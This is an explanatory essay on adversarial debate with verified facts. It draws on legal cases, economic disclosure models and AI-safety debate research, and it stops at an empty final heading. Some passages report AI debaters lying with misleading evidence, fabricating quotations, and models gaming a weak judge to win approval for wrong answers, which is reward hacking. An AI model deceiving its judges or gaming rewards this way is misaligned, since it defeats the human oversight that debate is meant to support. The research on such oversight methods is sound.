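# Adversarial Debate with Verified Facts: Whether It Finds the Correct Side and the Fair One

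## The procedure and the two questions asked of it

In adversarial debate with verified facts, two parties argue opposite sides of a disputed question before a judge who knows less about it than they do. They may rely only on facts that someone has checked, and the party making the claim has to overcome the judge's doubts. Courts and arbitrators have long worked in roughly this way. Economists have modelled it since the 1980s, and AI researchers have studied a version of it since 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Most of this work concerns whether the procedure finds the right answer, which is a separate question from whether that answer is fair.

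### A dispute over a roof

A contractor agrees to replace the roof of a client's storage shed for $20,000. Halfway through, the contractor finds that some of the old timber will not hold a screw, replaces it, and adds $1,300 to the bill. The client pays the $20,000 and refuses to pay the rest. The contractor insists that the client agreed to the extra cost over the phone. The client denies it, and they go to a judge.

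The contractor, who asserts the claim, is the proponent, and the client, who argues against it, is the opponent. The judge will consider only records that an assistant has checked against their source. Four have passed: the signed contract, the supplier's receipt for the timber, dated photographs of the old boards, and a phone company's log of a four-minute call between the parties on the day of the discovery. The contractor's memory of the call has not passed, because nobody can check it.

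The contractor opens with the receipt and the photographs. The client answers with the contract, which sets a single price and does not mention replacement timber. The contractor then produces the phone log, and the client points out that it shows how long a call lasted but not what was said. The judge thinks an agreement is possible but not likely enough, and finds for the client.

The invented roof dispute resembles a real one, *Slip Tube Enterprises Ltd v. Super Soil Inc* (2019), decided by the Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal. Slip Tube had replaced a shelter roof and billed for extras, including $1,400 for a second lift and $1,268.40 for lumber. It admitted that it had not sought approval first and said it had only one day to do the work. The tribunal held no oral hearing, required Slip Tube to prove its case on a balance of probabilities, and dismissed the whole claim. Slip Tube said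 it had built a new header because the client left wires in place, but that part of the claim failed because its invoices did not identify or price the work. The tribunal may accept any information it considers relevant, even if a court would not admit it, so the parties are not limited to verified facts.

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR, 2025) offer an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Human arbitrators revise its work where needed and authorise every award.

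### The parts of the procedure

Several rules shaped the verdict on the roof, and a designer could have set each differently. One rule defined the question. In the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions on building "extras", the question is whether the parties had an express or implied agreement to pay the builder. A broader question, such as whether the client behaved well, would have made other facts relevant. Another rule defined the sides, which is easy to do when one party wants money from the other and harder when a question has five plausible answers.

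The admission rule determines which statements may enter the debate, and here it kept out the contractor's memory of the call. The order and number of turns also affected what the judge saw. If the debate had stopped after the opening statement, the judge would have seen a receipt and some photographs but not the contract. The winner rule, which the judge announces beforehand, determines the verdict from what the parties have shown. In this case, the contractor wins if an agreement to pay is more likely than not. The burden of proof, which lay on the contractor, determines who loses when the evidence does not settle the matter.

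Theorists divide the procedure in much the same way. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, Glazer and Rubinstein separate the debate procedure (who speaks when, and which arguments the parties may raise) from the persuasion rule, their term for the winner rule. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI debate, treats a protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge evaluates them.

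### How a judge who knows less can decide well

A judge usually has some belief about a dispute before seeing the evidence, called a prior belief. Suppose the judge's experience of similar disputes puts the probability that the client agreed to pay at 30%, and that the log shows a call on the day in question in 80% of disputes where the client agreed and 40% of those where the client did not. Out of 100 such disputes, 30 involve an agreement, and 24 of those show a call. The other 70 involve no agreement, and 28 of those show a call. So 24 of the 52 disputes with a call involve an agreement, and the call raises the judge's belief from 30% to an updated belief of 24/52, or about 46%, which still favors the client.

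Experimenters can measure a debate the same way, by comparing answers before and after it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was true, showed them a debate, and asked again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. People who instead had a single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve.

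Hearing from a second party should help partly because the dispute is a zero-sum game, meaning that every dollar the contractor wins is a dollar the client loses. The parties have nothing to gain by jointly hiding a fact from the judge, since any fact that matters is worth money to one of them.

The benefit can be counted in Glazer and Rubinstein's small model. In the roof example, the right verdict would depend on five points, numbered one to five. Each point is equally likely to favour the contractor or the client, independently of the others, and the right verdict goes to whoever has at least three. Both parties know which side each point favours, but the judge does not. The contractor goes first, and each party may show the judge one point in its own favour. Neither can misstate a point. Under the rule the judge announces, if the contractor shows point one, two, three or four, the client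 wins only by showing the next-numbered point. If the contractor shows point five, or nothing, the client wins.

Suppose points one and three favour the contractor, and points two, four and five favour the client. The client can win by answering point one with point two, or point three with point four. Neither side can do better by switching. A set of strategies is an equilibrium when no party can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and theorists use equilibria to predict what capable parties will do under a given set of rules. In this case, the equilibrium leads the judge to the correct side.

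The rule does not always pick the correct side. If only points one and two favour the contractor, the contractor shows point one, the client cannot show point two, and the weaker case wins. Of the 32 possible combinations, the rule picks the wrong side in five and the correct side in 27, although the judge sees at most two of the five points. A judge who inspected two points at random would pick the correct side in 22 combinations on average. The model assumes that both parties know everything and play without error, which may not be true of real parties.

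### From the courtroom to AI training

In *Herring v. New York* (1975), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges sitting without a jury refuse to hear closing arguments. The Court recounted that an English criminal trial in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries was in essence an argument between the defendant and counsel for the Crown. It said the "very premise" of adversary criminal justice is that "partisan advocacy on both sides of a case" will best ensure that the guilty are convicted and the innocent go free. The Court did not set out to test this premise.

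Economists have been less willing to take it on trust. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between parties who supply verifiable information brings out everything relevant. They found that a strategically sophisticated decision-maker who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition at all. For a decision-maker without these advantages, competition is not generally enough, although it can be when the parties' interests are strongly opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica trace to that paper one sufficient condition for full disclosure, which is that some party wants the truth known, whatever it is. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared two-sided argument with an arbitrator's own investigation. The two-sided procedure was strictly better, even when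 the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties, because it allowed the burden of proof to be placed effectively.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by debate. People can train a system by rewarding good answers only if they can recognise them. For harder tasks, two AI systems each state an answer to a question, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and each system learns to maximise its chance of winning. OpenAI's summary, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

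The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say this is an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not in others. Their best intuition for the claim comes from the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good, but can watch two experts play on from that position and count the score at the end.

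The experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge is an image-recognition program that is never given the whole picture. Two debaters see all of it. Each first commits to a digit, one true and one false, and they take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has six. They cannot lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater can choose misleading ones. With six random pixels, the judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels from the debaters, it chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the judge picks from ten digits in the first case and two in the second. When the dishonest debater did not have to commit and won if the judge chose any of the wrong digits among the ten, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time, still clearly better than the result with random pixels.

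Most of the successful lies claimed that a digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the admission rule, which let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. An honest debater therefore could not show an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

In a second game, people debated whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, including lies, but each could also reveal one pixel, which had to be shown truthfully. An honest debater might point to a small rectangle and say its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar then has to call it something else, such as a blade of grass, and explain why the rectangle has no green at its top or bottom. Eventually the two disagree about a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found that the honest debater usually won, but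 they ran no formal experiment. They also acknowledged that the method needs evidence the debaters cannot fake, so debate would not help determine whether a hidden coin had landed heads.

Later work supports the hope, with conditions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to win approval for wrong solutions. With a critic arguing back, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques, because long ones swayed the judge regardless of merit. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that a critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers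 from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's statements instead of just repeating them.

### Correct and fair

Glazer and Rubinstein measure a debate by how often the judge reaches the conclusion he or she would have reached knowing everything the parties know. The correct side is the one a judge with that knowledge would choose. Which side is correct depends on the standard used, which in the roof dispute is what the parties agreed the client would pay.

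By that measure, the verdict on the roof may have been a mistake. The admission rule excluded the call, but if the client did say "go ahead, I'll cover the timber", a judge who had heard it would have found for the contractor.

Suppose the contract also says that no change to the work or the price takes effect until both parties have signed it in writing. In *Rock Advertising Ltd v MWB Business Exchange Centres Ltd* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case, a tenant more than £12,000 behind on its office fees had proposed a new payment schedule over the phone. The landlord's credit controller denied agreeing to it. The trial judge found that she had agreed, but the tenant still lost because the contract contained a similar clause. The Supreme Court accepted that a party might act on such a change and then be unable to enforce it. It said the "safeguard against injustice" lay in estoppel, a doctrine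 that can stop people from going back on what they led others to rely on. Estoppel requires more than a spoken promise, because the other side must also have clearly signalled that the change was valid without a signature.

Under that rule, a judge with a full recording of the call would still find for the client, unless the client had said or done something more. If the client had not, the verdict is correct, but people can disagree about whether it is fair. The client asked for the timber, promised to pay for it, and now has a sound roof for $1,300 less than it cost. Someone who thinks fairness means holding people to the terms they signed will accept that outcome, while someone who thinks people should get paid for what they contribute will object. They can agree on every record in the file and on the content of the call, so no further fact would settle their disagreement. They hold different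 fairness standards, which are principles for deciding which outcome is fair given the facts. A verdict can also be incorrect and still seem fair. A judge who overlooked the clause and awarded the $1,300 would have picked the wrong side, but plenty of people would call the result fair.

A legislature can try to make the correct side also the fair one by requiring the judge to apply principles of fairness. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, for example, must apply "principles of law and fairness". A debate before such a judge could in theory find the fair side, but only after someone has decided which principles of fairness the judge should apply.

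## What it means to admit only verified facts

In the roof dispute, the judge admitted a phone company's log but not the contractor's memory of the call, although both may have been accurate. A contractor who never spoke to the client could still claim to remember a call, but could not produce the phone company's record of one. Economists base their definition of verifiable statements on this difference in what a person could present if the truth were otherwise.

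### Vague or silent, but never false

A state of the world is a full description of the facts that matter to the verdict. Suppose the only open question is how much extra the client agreed to pay, and the possible answers are nothing, $700 and $1,300. Each answer is one state. The message "$1,300" leaves one state open, "at least $700" leaves two, and silence leaves all three. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, call a message verifiable if the states it leaves open include the true one, a definition they take from Milgrom and Roberts. In symbols, a message m is a set of states, and a party may send it in state θ only if θ ∈ m.

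If the client agreed to $700, the contractor may say "$700", "at least $700", "at most $700" or nothing. The contractor may not say "$1,300" or "either nothing or $1,300". "At least $700" would suit the contractor best, since a careless judge might hear it and think of $1,300, and the rule doesn't prevent that.

This definition lets a party prove anything that is true, which real parties often cannot do. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012), in *Implementation with partial provability*, therefore give each party its own list of what it can prove in each state. Nobody can prove a falsehood. If a record proves exactly a certain statement, the record must exist whenever that statement is true. For example, if phone companies sometimes lose their logs, a log proves that the parties spoke and the company kept the record, which is a narrower statement than "the parties spoke".

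Their example is proving whether someone can play the piano. Someone who can play proves it by playing a piece, but someone who can't play cannot prove that they can't, because a pianist could make the same random noises. The client in the roof dispute has the same difficulty, because a person who never agreed to pay usually has no evidence of that.

A message refutes a state if nobody could have sent it in that state. The phone log refutes the state in which the parties never spoke that day, but not the states in which they spoke and agreed or spoke without agreeing. It therefore shifted the judge's belief without settling whether they had agreed.

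The rule also does not require anyone to produce evidence. Ben-Porath and Lipman point out that a judge can have a document seized if she knows it is in a particular bank safe, but that judges often do not know whether a document exists. A judge who punishes contractors for not producing a recording will also punish those who never had one. What the judge may infer from the contractor's silence is a separate problem.

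### Why free talk does not help

Economists call a message cheap talk when a party can send it without any direct loss, whatever the truth is. Ben-Porath and Lipman explain why cheap talk between opponents cannot make the verdict follow the truth. The contractor wants the $1,300 whether or not the client agreed to pay it, and the client wants to keep the money either way. Without evidence, each can also say the same things in both cases, so the parties are playing the same game whether or not the client agreed.

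In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a given party the same chance of winning. Suppose the contractor's chance under some winner rule is 40%. Both parties know the truth and the game does not change with it, so the contractor wins 40% of the time whether or not the client agreed. The judge would do at least as well by hearing nothing and choosing whichever side seemed more likely to be right at the start.

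Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove a related result for AI debate. In their model, a question has two possible answers, and each debater argues for one. The judge begins with both debaters' initial reasoning and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given evidence. Each message can shift the judge's belief by only a limited amount. The debaters care only about winning and lose nothing by sending messages.

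R₀ is the judge's error rate without the debate. V is the error rate with it, when the judge uses the best available rule and the debaters settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge. If the debaters' statements are unverified, V = R₀. In the roof dispute, the judge finds for the client after seeing the phone log and will be wrong in 46% of such cases. An exchange of unverified statements may leave that rate at 46%.

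The proof has two parts. The judge can always ignore the debate, so the best rule does no worse than R₀. But the debate also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which what the debaters say is unrelated to the truth and the judge can do no better than R₀.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a worst case. Other researchers have found that competitive debate can inform a judge, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the debaters in those experiments reached a better equilibrium. The zero-sum argument makes that explanation less plausible. If both debaters know the answer and can say anything without penalty, no equilibrium gets the judge below R₀. Where debate did help, one of those assumptions probably failed. A likely candidate is the assumption that a false answer is as easy to argue for as a true one, because lying is harder when the judge can check even part of an argument. Irving and colleagues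 rejected that assumption when they proposed that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

In practice, debate can leave a judge worse off. Chen and colleagues had language models look for mistakes in another model's answers, and scored them out of 100, giving more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 alone. When it debated Llama 3.1 70B and also acted as judge, the score fell to 56.4, and with DeepSeek-R1 as the other debater it fell to 24.9. When Llama judged its debate with GPT-4o-mini, the score was 80.2, so the result depended heavily on the judge. The theorem does not predict these losses, because an ideal judge would ignore worthless talk. Chen and colleagues blame fabricated evidence and overconfident claims, which the judges failed to discount. All of these models are well behind the best of 2026, and a stronger judge may be harder to fool,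 but the theorem already assumes a judge who reasons perfectly.

Even limited verification can help. *Communication with partially verifiable information*, by Burdea, Montero and Sefton, reports laboratory experiments in which an informed sender sent a receiver a two-part message. In one version, the receiver could verify neither part. In the others, the receiver could see proof of one part, chosen by either the receiver or the sender. Evidence helped the receiver, although there was no second sender to dispute the message.

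### When a lie has a price

Many false statements are possible but take effort and put a reputation at risk, as forging a receipt does. *Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) studies two fully informed parties with opposed interests. Each can misreport the facts but incurs a loss that grows with the size of the lie.

In Vaccari's introductory example, the strength of the proponent's case is a number, and the proponent should win if it is zero or more. Each party reports a number to the judge. A party gains 1 if it wins and loses the amount by which its report differs from the true number. The judge averages the two reports and finds for the proponent if the average is zero or more.

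Suppose the true strength is 1/2. To win, the opponent would have to report less than −1/2, and the penalty for that lie exceeds the value of winning. So the opponent tells the truth, and the proponent can do the same. If the true strength is only 1/4, the opponent's penalty for reporting just below −1/4 is little more than 1/2, so the lie is worthwhile if the proponent tells the truth. The proponent then has a reason to exaggerate in self-defence, which makes lying less attractive to the opponent.

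In the equilibrium Vaccari describes, when the true strength θ is 1/4, each party tells the truth half the time. Otherwise the proponent reports a random number between 1/4 and 3/4, and the opponent a random number between −3/4 and −1/4. A lying opponent always beats a truthful proponent and beats an exaggerating one half the time, so the judge picks the wrong side with probability 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/4), or 37.5%. For any θ between 0 and 1/2, the error rate is (1 − 4θ²)/2, which is close to 50% when θ is near 0 and falls to zero at 1/2, so the deterrent to lying protects the judge much less in close cases than in clear ones.

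Vaccari finds other equilibria in which the judge always decides correctly. They depend on the judge treating an unexpected pair of reports as a sign that a party deliberately acted against its own interest, and they no longer hold if there are small errors in how the judge receives the reports.

Punishment can make lying unprofitable. Suppose an auditor re-examines one dispute in ten and always detects a false claim, and a contractor caught lying must return the $1,300 and pay a fine. Lying gains $1,300 nine times in ten and costs the fine once in ten, so a fine above $11,700 makes it unprofitable. A contractor who weighs those odds won't lie, so the judge can treat what the contractor says as verified. If the fine is smaller, or the contractor could never pay it, the judge's situation is closer to Vaccari's.

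Ben-Porath and Lipman are more hopeful, because they design procedures that work even if parties can forge evidence, as long as forging costs something, however little. Their conclusion differs from Vaccari's partly because their judge can order payments between the parties beyond what the verdict requires, while Vaccari's can only choose a side. The threat of these payments is enough, so in equilibrium the judge never orders them.

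### How little a party has to prove

Checking every statement takes a lot of work, and it may be unnecessary when the parties' interests are opposed. Lipman and Seppi (1992), in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, showed that all the relevant information can come out in equilibrium even when the parties can prove very little. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) found that a judge who knows very little about the parties' preferences or strategies can still reach full and correct conclusions from surprisingly little proof, if the judge knows that the parties want conflicting decisions. Any mistaken conclusion then hurts one of the parties, who has a reason to correct it.

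Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, summarise the resulting rule as believing one party unless the other refutes its claim. They use the five-point version of the roof dispute to show how well such a rule can work. A party needs three points to deserve the verdict, and when each party can show only one, even the best rule gets three of the 32 combinations wrong.

Now suppose the contractor can make a claim without proving it. The contractor names three points that it says are in its favour, and the client wins only by proving that one of them favours the client. If at least three points really favour the contractor, it names three of those and the client has no answer. If fewer than three do, the list must include at least one point that the client can prove favours the client. The judge picks the correct side in all 32 combinations, and nobody has to prove more than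 one point. The judge can rely on the contractor's unproved list only because the client can rebut it with proof. An admission rule could therefore allow unproved claims if it required proof for rebuttals.

The result holds only if the parties have opposed interests and both know the truth. Ben-Porath and Lipman add that Lipman and Seppi assume all parties can prove the same things, and mostly consider procedures in which each party speaks once, in turn. In the five-point example, if point five favours the client but the client has no document to show it, a contractor with exactly two of the first four points can add point five to the list and win. That happens in six of the 32 combinations. The rule also fails if the client does not know which side a point favours, or if the contractor has secretly paid the client to keep quiet.

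Whom the judge believes by default also matters. In the roof dispute, believing the contractor unless the client refutes the claim would work badly, because the client cannot easily prove that nobody agreed to anything. Believing the client unless the contractor produces evidence, such as a text message confirming the price, would work well if every agreement left such evidence, but honest contractors would lose whenever an agreement left none.

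No winner rule can fully solve that problem. If the parties can show exactly the same evidence whether or not they agreed, they are again playing the same game in both states. So wherever the verdict should differ between two states, at least one party's available evidence must differ too. Ben-Porath and Lipman call this condition measurability. They prove that it is also sufficient if there are at least two parties, there are some limits on what is at stake, and the judge can order large enough payments between the parties.

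### Checking facts in AI debates

An AI debate needs fact checks that are quick and don't require a human investigator. In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the software did the checking, because a debater could choose which pixel to reveal but could not alter it.

In a quotation check, the debater marks a passage as a quotation, a program searches the source for the same sequence of characters, and the judge sees whether it found a match. Chen and colleagues use this kind of check in their own debate format, in which the two models try to inform the judge instead of trying to win. The models also look for weaknesses in their own claims and state how confident they are. This format did better on average than competitive debate for all six pairs of models. It changed both the debaters' goal and the checks on their evidence, so the comparison does not show how much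 the quotation check contributed.

Matching a quotation to its source shows that the source contains those words, but not that they are true. Similarly, a program can confirm that a cited document exists and contains the passage, but someone still has to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

Code can settle some questions more directly. If the contractor claims that the timber invoices add up to $1,300, the judge can run a short program to add them instead of trusting the contractor's arithmetic. But if a debater claims that a program sorts every list correctly, running it on a hundred lists shows only that it worked on those hundred. The debater who wrote the test may also have avoided the lists on which the program fails.

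### What the checks leave open

Suppose the roofing contract says, "The contractor may charge for replacement timber if the client approves the cost in writing." A contractor who quotes only the first seven words will pass an exact-match check. The client can correct this by quoting the rest, but only if the client still has a turn and the judge sees why the missing words matter. Debaters can also quote a passage in full and misread it. Chen and colleagues found dishonest debaters misinterpreting the requirements of the task, which an exact-match check would not catch. The check also would not stop a party from building a misleading case out of complete and accurate quotations.

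A genuine document can also contain false information. The supplier's receipt in the roof dispute may be authentic even if the supplier, a friend of the contractor, wrote down twice the real price. The assistant who checked the receipt against its source confirmed only that the supplier had issued it. To challenge the price, the client would need other evidence, such as the supplier's usual price list.

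Checkers can reject true claims and accept false ones. An exact-match program may reject an accurate quotation because the source has a scanning error or a different kind of hyphen. A checker that interprets evidence may also accept a false claim. Suppose it passes 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If the judge initially gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, a pass should raise that to about 89%, which is strong evidence but not proof. A party can also exploit the checker by submitting many false claims. If the checker's errors are independent, a party that submits 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A designer can limit the number of submissions, penalise rejected ones, or show the judge how many the checker rejected.

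Some relevant facts cannot pass any available check, and excluding them can produce a wrong verdict, as it may have done with the contractor's memory of the call. Admitting that memory labeled as "unverified" leaves the judge to decide how much weight to give it. If a dishonest contractor would tell the same story equally well, the judge should give it no weight, but a real judge may find it hard to ignore a vivid account. Another option is to admit the story only as a claim that the client can refute, which helps only if the client has evidence against it.

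The judge also needs a reason to trust the checker. If an AI model reports that the documents are genuine, the judge may be unable to verify that report. Adding a second model to check the first doesn't solve this, because the judge must then trust the second model, and it is especially unhelpful if both make the same mistakes. A quotation check is easier to trust because either party can repeat the search, provided that everyone has the same copy of the source. The same is true of code that both parties can run. For checks that require judgement, the designer can give the opponent the underlying record and a chance to contest the checker's finding. The opponent has an incentive to look for mistakes that favour the proponent, but will find them only if the record contains enough evidence to reveal them.

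## Reading a party's silence sceptically

A rule against false statements still lets a party leave out facts. The judge can often work out what is missing, because a party with better evidence would have shown it. Sceptical inference means taking a party's silence on a point as evidence that the truth about that point would hurt its case.

### A claimant who proves "at least 40"

Suppose the new roof leaks and ruins some of the 100 identical crates that the client keeps in the shed. The client is now the proponent and claims the value of the ruined crates from the contractor. Showing the judge a ruined crate proves that it is ruined, so a client who lost 60 crates can prove any loss up to 60 but no more. The judge wants to compensate the client for exactly the number ruined, and at the start thinks every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

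The client produces 40 ruined crates, which proves a loss of at least 40. A trusting judge might award 70, the average of the losses still possible. Under that rule, every client does best by producing every ruined crate. A client who had lost 90, for example, would show all 90 and be awarded 95. Only clients who lost exactly 40 would therefore produce 40, and a judge who realises this awards 40.

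Clients could not avoid this by agreeing to hold back. Suppose everyone who lost 40 or more agreed to show exactly 40, and the judge, knowing this, awarded 70. Clients who lost more than 70 would do better by showing everything. The clients still showing 40 would then have lost between 40 and 70, so the judge would lower the award to 55. Clients who lost more than 55 would show everything next, and the award would keep falling until only those who lost exactly 40 remained, a process economists call unravelling. By the same reasoning, the judge would award nothing to a client who showed no losses.

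Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version using a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but he cannot misreport it. He earns more when the buyer buys more. A buyer who hears that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard might infer that it does not exceed it by much. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and notes that Grossman made essentially the same argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

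In the proof, let v be the award the judge would make after seeing all of a client's evidence, and a the award the judge makes after seeing what the client chooses to show. The client could always have shown everything, so a is never less than v. But the judge sets a equal to the average of v among clients who show the same thing, so a and v have the same average across all clients. Since a is never less than v, this means a = v for every client. Clients may still withhold evidence, but only evidence that would not change the award.

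Milgrom has to rule out one odd equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He does this by requiring the buyer to respond sensibly to any report, even an unexpected one.

### What the argument assumes

The judge must know what the client wants. The client presumably wants a larger award, but one who had hidden the stock from the tax office might prefer to prove a smaller loss. A judge who took that client's silence to mean a small loss would be mistaken. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* examines parties whose preferred decision varies with the facts. It finds that disclosure depends on how the party's and the judge's preferred decisions change with the facts, and not directly on how much the two disagree.

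The client's proof must also be precise enough. If the crates are sealed on pallets of ten and the client can prove losses only in whole pallets, proof of four ruined pallets could mean any loss from 40 to 49 crates. The best the judge can do is award the average, 44.5.

A judge with limited time cannot hear every fact. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose ten inspectors scored the roof and the contractor, who may call only three, calls those who gave it 9, 8 and 7. The judge should assume that the other seven gave it 7 or less, but can't tell whether they gave it 7 or 2.

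The most demanding assumption is that the judge knows what evidence the party has. Milgrom acknowledges that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which judges can rarely do.

### When the records may not exist

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies parties who may have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none, an approach it traces to Dye (1985) and Shin (1994). This uncertainty stops the unravelling, because silence may come from an honest party with nothing to show.

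Suppose half of the contractors who claim a spoken agreement really had one, and 80% of those have a text message confirming it. Contractors whose claims are false have no such message. In 100 disputes, 50 claims are true, and in 40 of those the contractor shows the message. The other 60 contractors are silent, and 10 of them are telling the truth. Silence therefore lowers the judge's belief in the claim from 50% to 10/60, or about 17%. If only half of the true claims came with a message, 25 of the 75 silent contractors would be telling the truth, and silence would lower the belief only to about 33%.

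In general, if p is the belief before the hearing and q is the share of true claims that come with proof, the belief after silence is p(1 − q)/(1 − pq). With p at 50%, the results are:

| True claims that come with proof | Belief after silence | True claims without proof, per 100 disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50 |
| 50% | 33% | 25 |
| 80% | 17% | 10 |
| 90% | 9% | 5 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

A judge who always assumes the worst treats every dispute as if it belonged in the bottom row. This can do a lot of harm when most claims are true. Suppose 80 claims in 100 are true and half of the true ones come with proof. Of the 60 silent contractors, 40 are telling the truth, so a silent contractor is still probably right. If the judge rejects all 60 claims, he stops 20 false ones but wrongs 40 honest contractors.

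Suppose the judge in the ruined-crates example can choose any award. Suppose also that one client in five had to throw the crates away before anyone counted them, however many there were, and cannot prove it. In Kartik and colleagues' model, the judge's belief after silence is a weighted average over parties who have no evidence and parties who are hiding weak evidence. For the crates, this gives an award of about 31 to a client who shows nothing. Clients who still have the crates and lost fewer than 31 therefore keep quiet and are overpaid. A client who lost 90 and threw them away also gets 31, and so is underpaid.

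If the judge instead awards nothing for silence, every client who still has the crates shows them all and gets exactly the right amount. The clients who threw theirs away get nothing, although they lost 50 on average. The average error is nearly the same under both rules, about 9.5 crates if the judge awards 31 for silence and 10 if the judge awards nothing. But under the harsher rule, all of the error falls on honest clients who have no evidence.

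Silence is therefore more suspicious the more often an honest party would have the missing record. A missing invoice is suspicious if the business issues one for every sale, while a missing recording of a phone call means little, because few people record their calls. Designers can make records more common by requiring them in advance, for example with a contract clause that any extra cost be confirmed by text message. Jung and Kwon noted in 1988 that parties more likely to have evidence also disclose more of it. Once most honest parties have the record, a party has less to gain from withholding it.

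### Whether people are sceptical enough

Real judges may make the opposite mistake and trust silent parties too much. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders could disclose private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although under complete unravelling they would have gained nothing by withholding it.

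The senders had good reason to withhold information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted on their own beliefs. The main problem was that many of them were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

Suppose a judge awards 20 crates to a client who shows none, although every client still has the crates. Everyone who lost fewer than 20 then shows none. Their average loss is 9.5, so the award exceeds their loss by more than ten crates on average. A judge who later learned the true losses could notice the pattern and lower the award.

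Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism "in the absence of repeated feedback". Judges often don't get such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards what happened. A designer could provide some by having judges practise on old disputes whose answers are now known.

### What a second party adds

An opponent can make up for some of the judge's credulity. Suppose the client shows 40 ruined crates and the trusting judge is about to award 70. If the contractor can enter the shed and bring out the 60 dry crates, the award falls to 40, and the judge does not have to think about why the client stopped there. If the judge were about to award too little, the client could correct this by showing more crates.

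Milgrom and Roberts found that opposed interests can also make up for what the judge does not know. Suppose some of the crates were already damp before the leak. A judge who has never considered that possibility will not notice that the client hasn't mentioned it, but the contractor has a strong incentive to bring it up.

Milgrom and Roberts found that the same can happen when the parties' interests are not opposed, if the decision-maker wants to advance their welfare. Suppose two firms share a warehouse, and a manager wants to divide the space to maximize their combined profit. Under any worse division, at least one firm earns less, so it has a reason to produce the facts that would correct the division.

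When neither condition holds, a trusting judge may stay at 70. If an insurer will pay the award, the contractor may not care how large it is, and may prefer to stay on good terms with the client. Then neither party has a reason to mention the dry crates. A judge who knew the client's motives and understood unravelling could have reached 40 from the client's evidence alone. Milgrom and Roberts also found settings in which the judge needs both competing parties and sophisticated scepticism about what they say.

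Competition can even reduce what people learn. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example with two drug companies. For any consumer, each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half the consumers always buy the drug that seems better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of being highly effective is above 50%. Each company can either let every consumer find out whether its drug works for them or reveal nothing.

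If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34%, because some of the cautious consumers buy. If only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise their total sales, both would reveal.

The result changes if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each would then want to expose the rival's drug, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. More generally, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that if each party can, acting alone, bring about any more informative result that all the parties could produce together, competition never leaves people less informed than collusion would, at least when the parties do not choose their strategies at random. If the parties lack that ability, competition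 reveals less for some preferences they might have.

This result is a reason to give each side in a debate access to the other's records as well as its own. A contractor who may examine only the roof cannot show that the crates are dry. However, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that the parties choose what to reveal at the same time and that revealing it costs nothing. When parties take turns, as debaters do, each may keep quiet to avoid prompting the others to reveal something worse for it.

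### When showing evidence costs money

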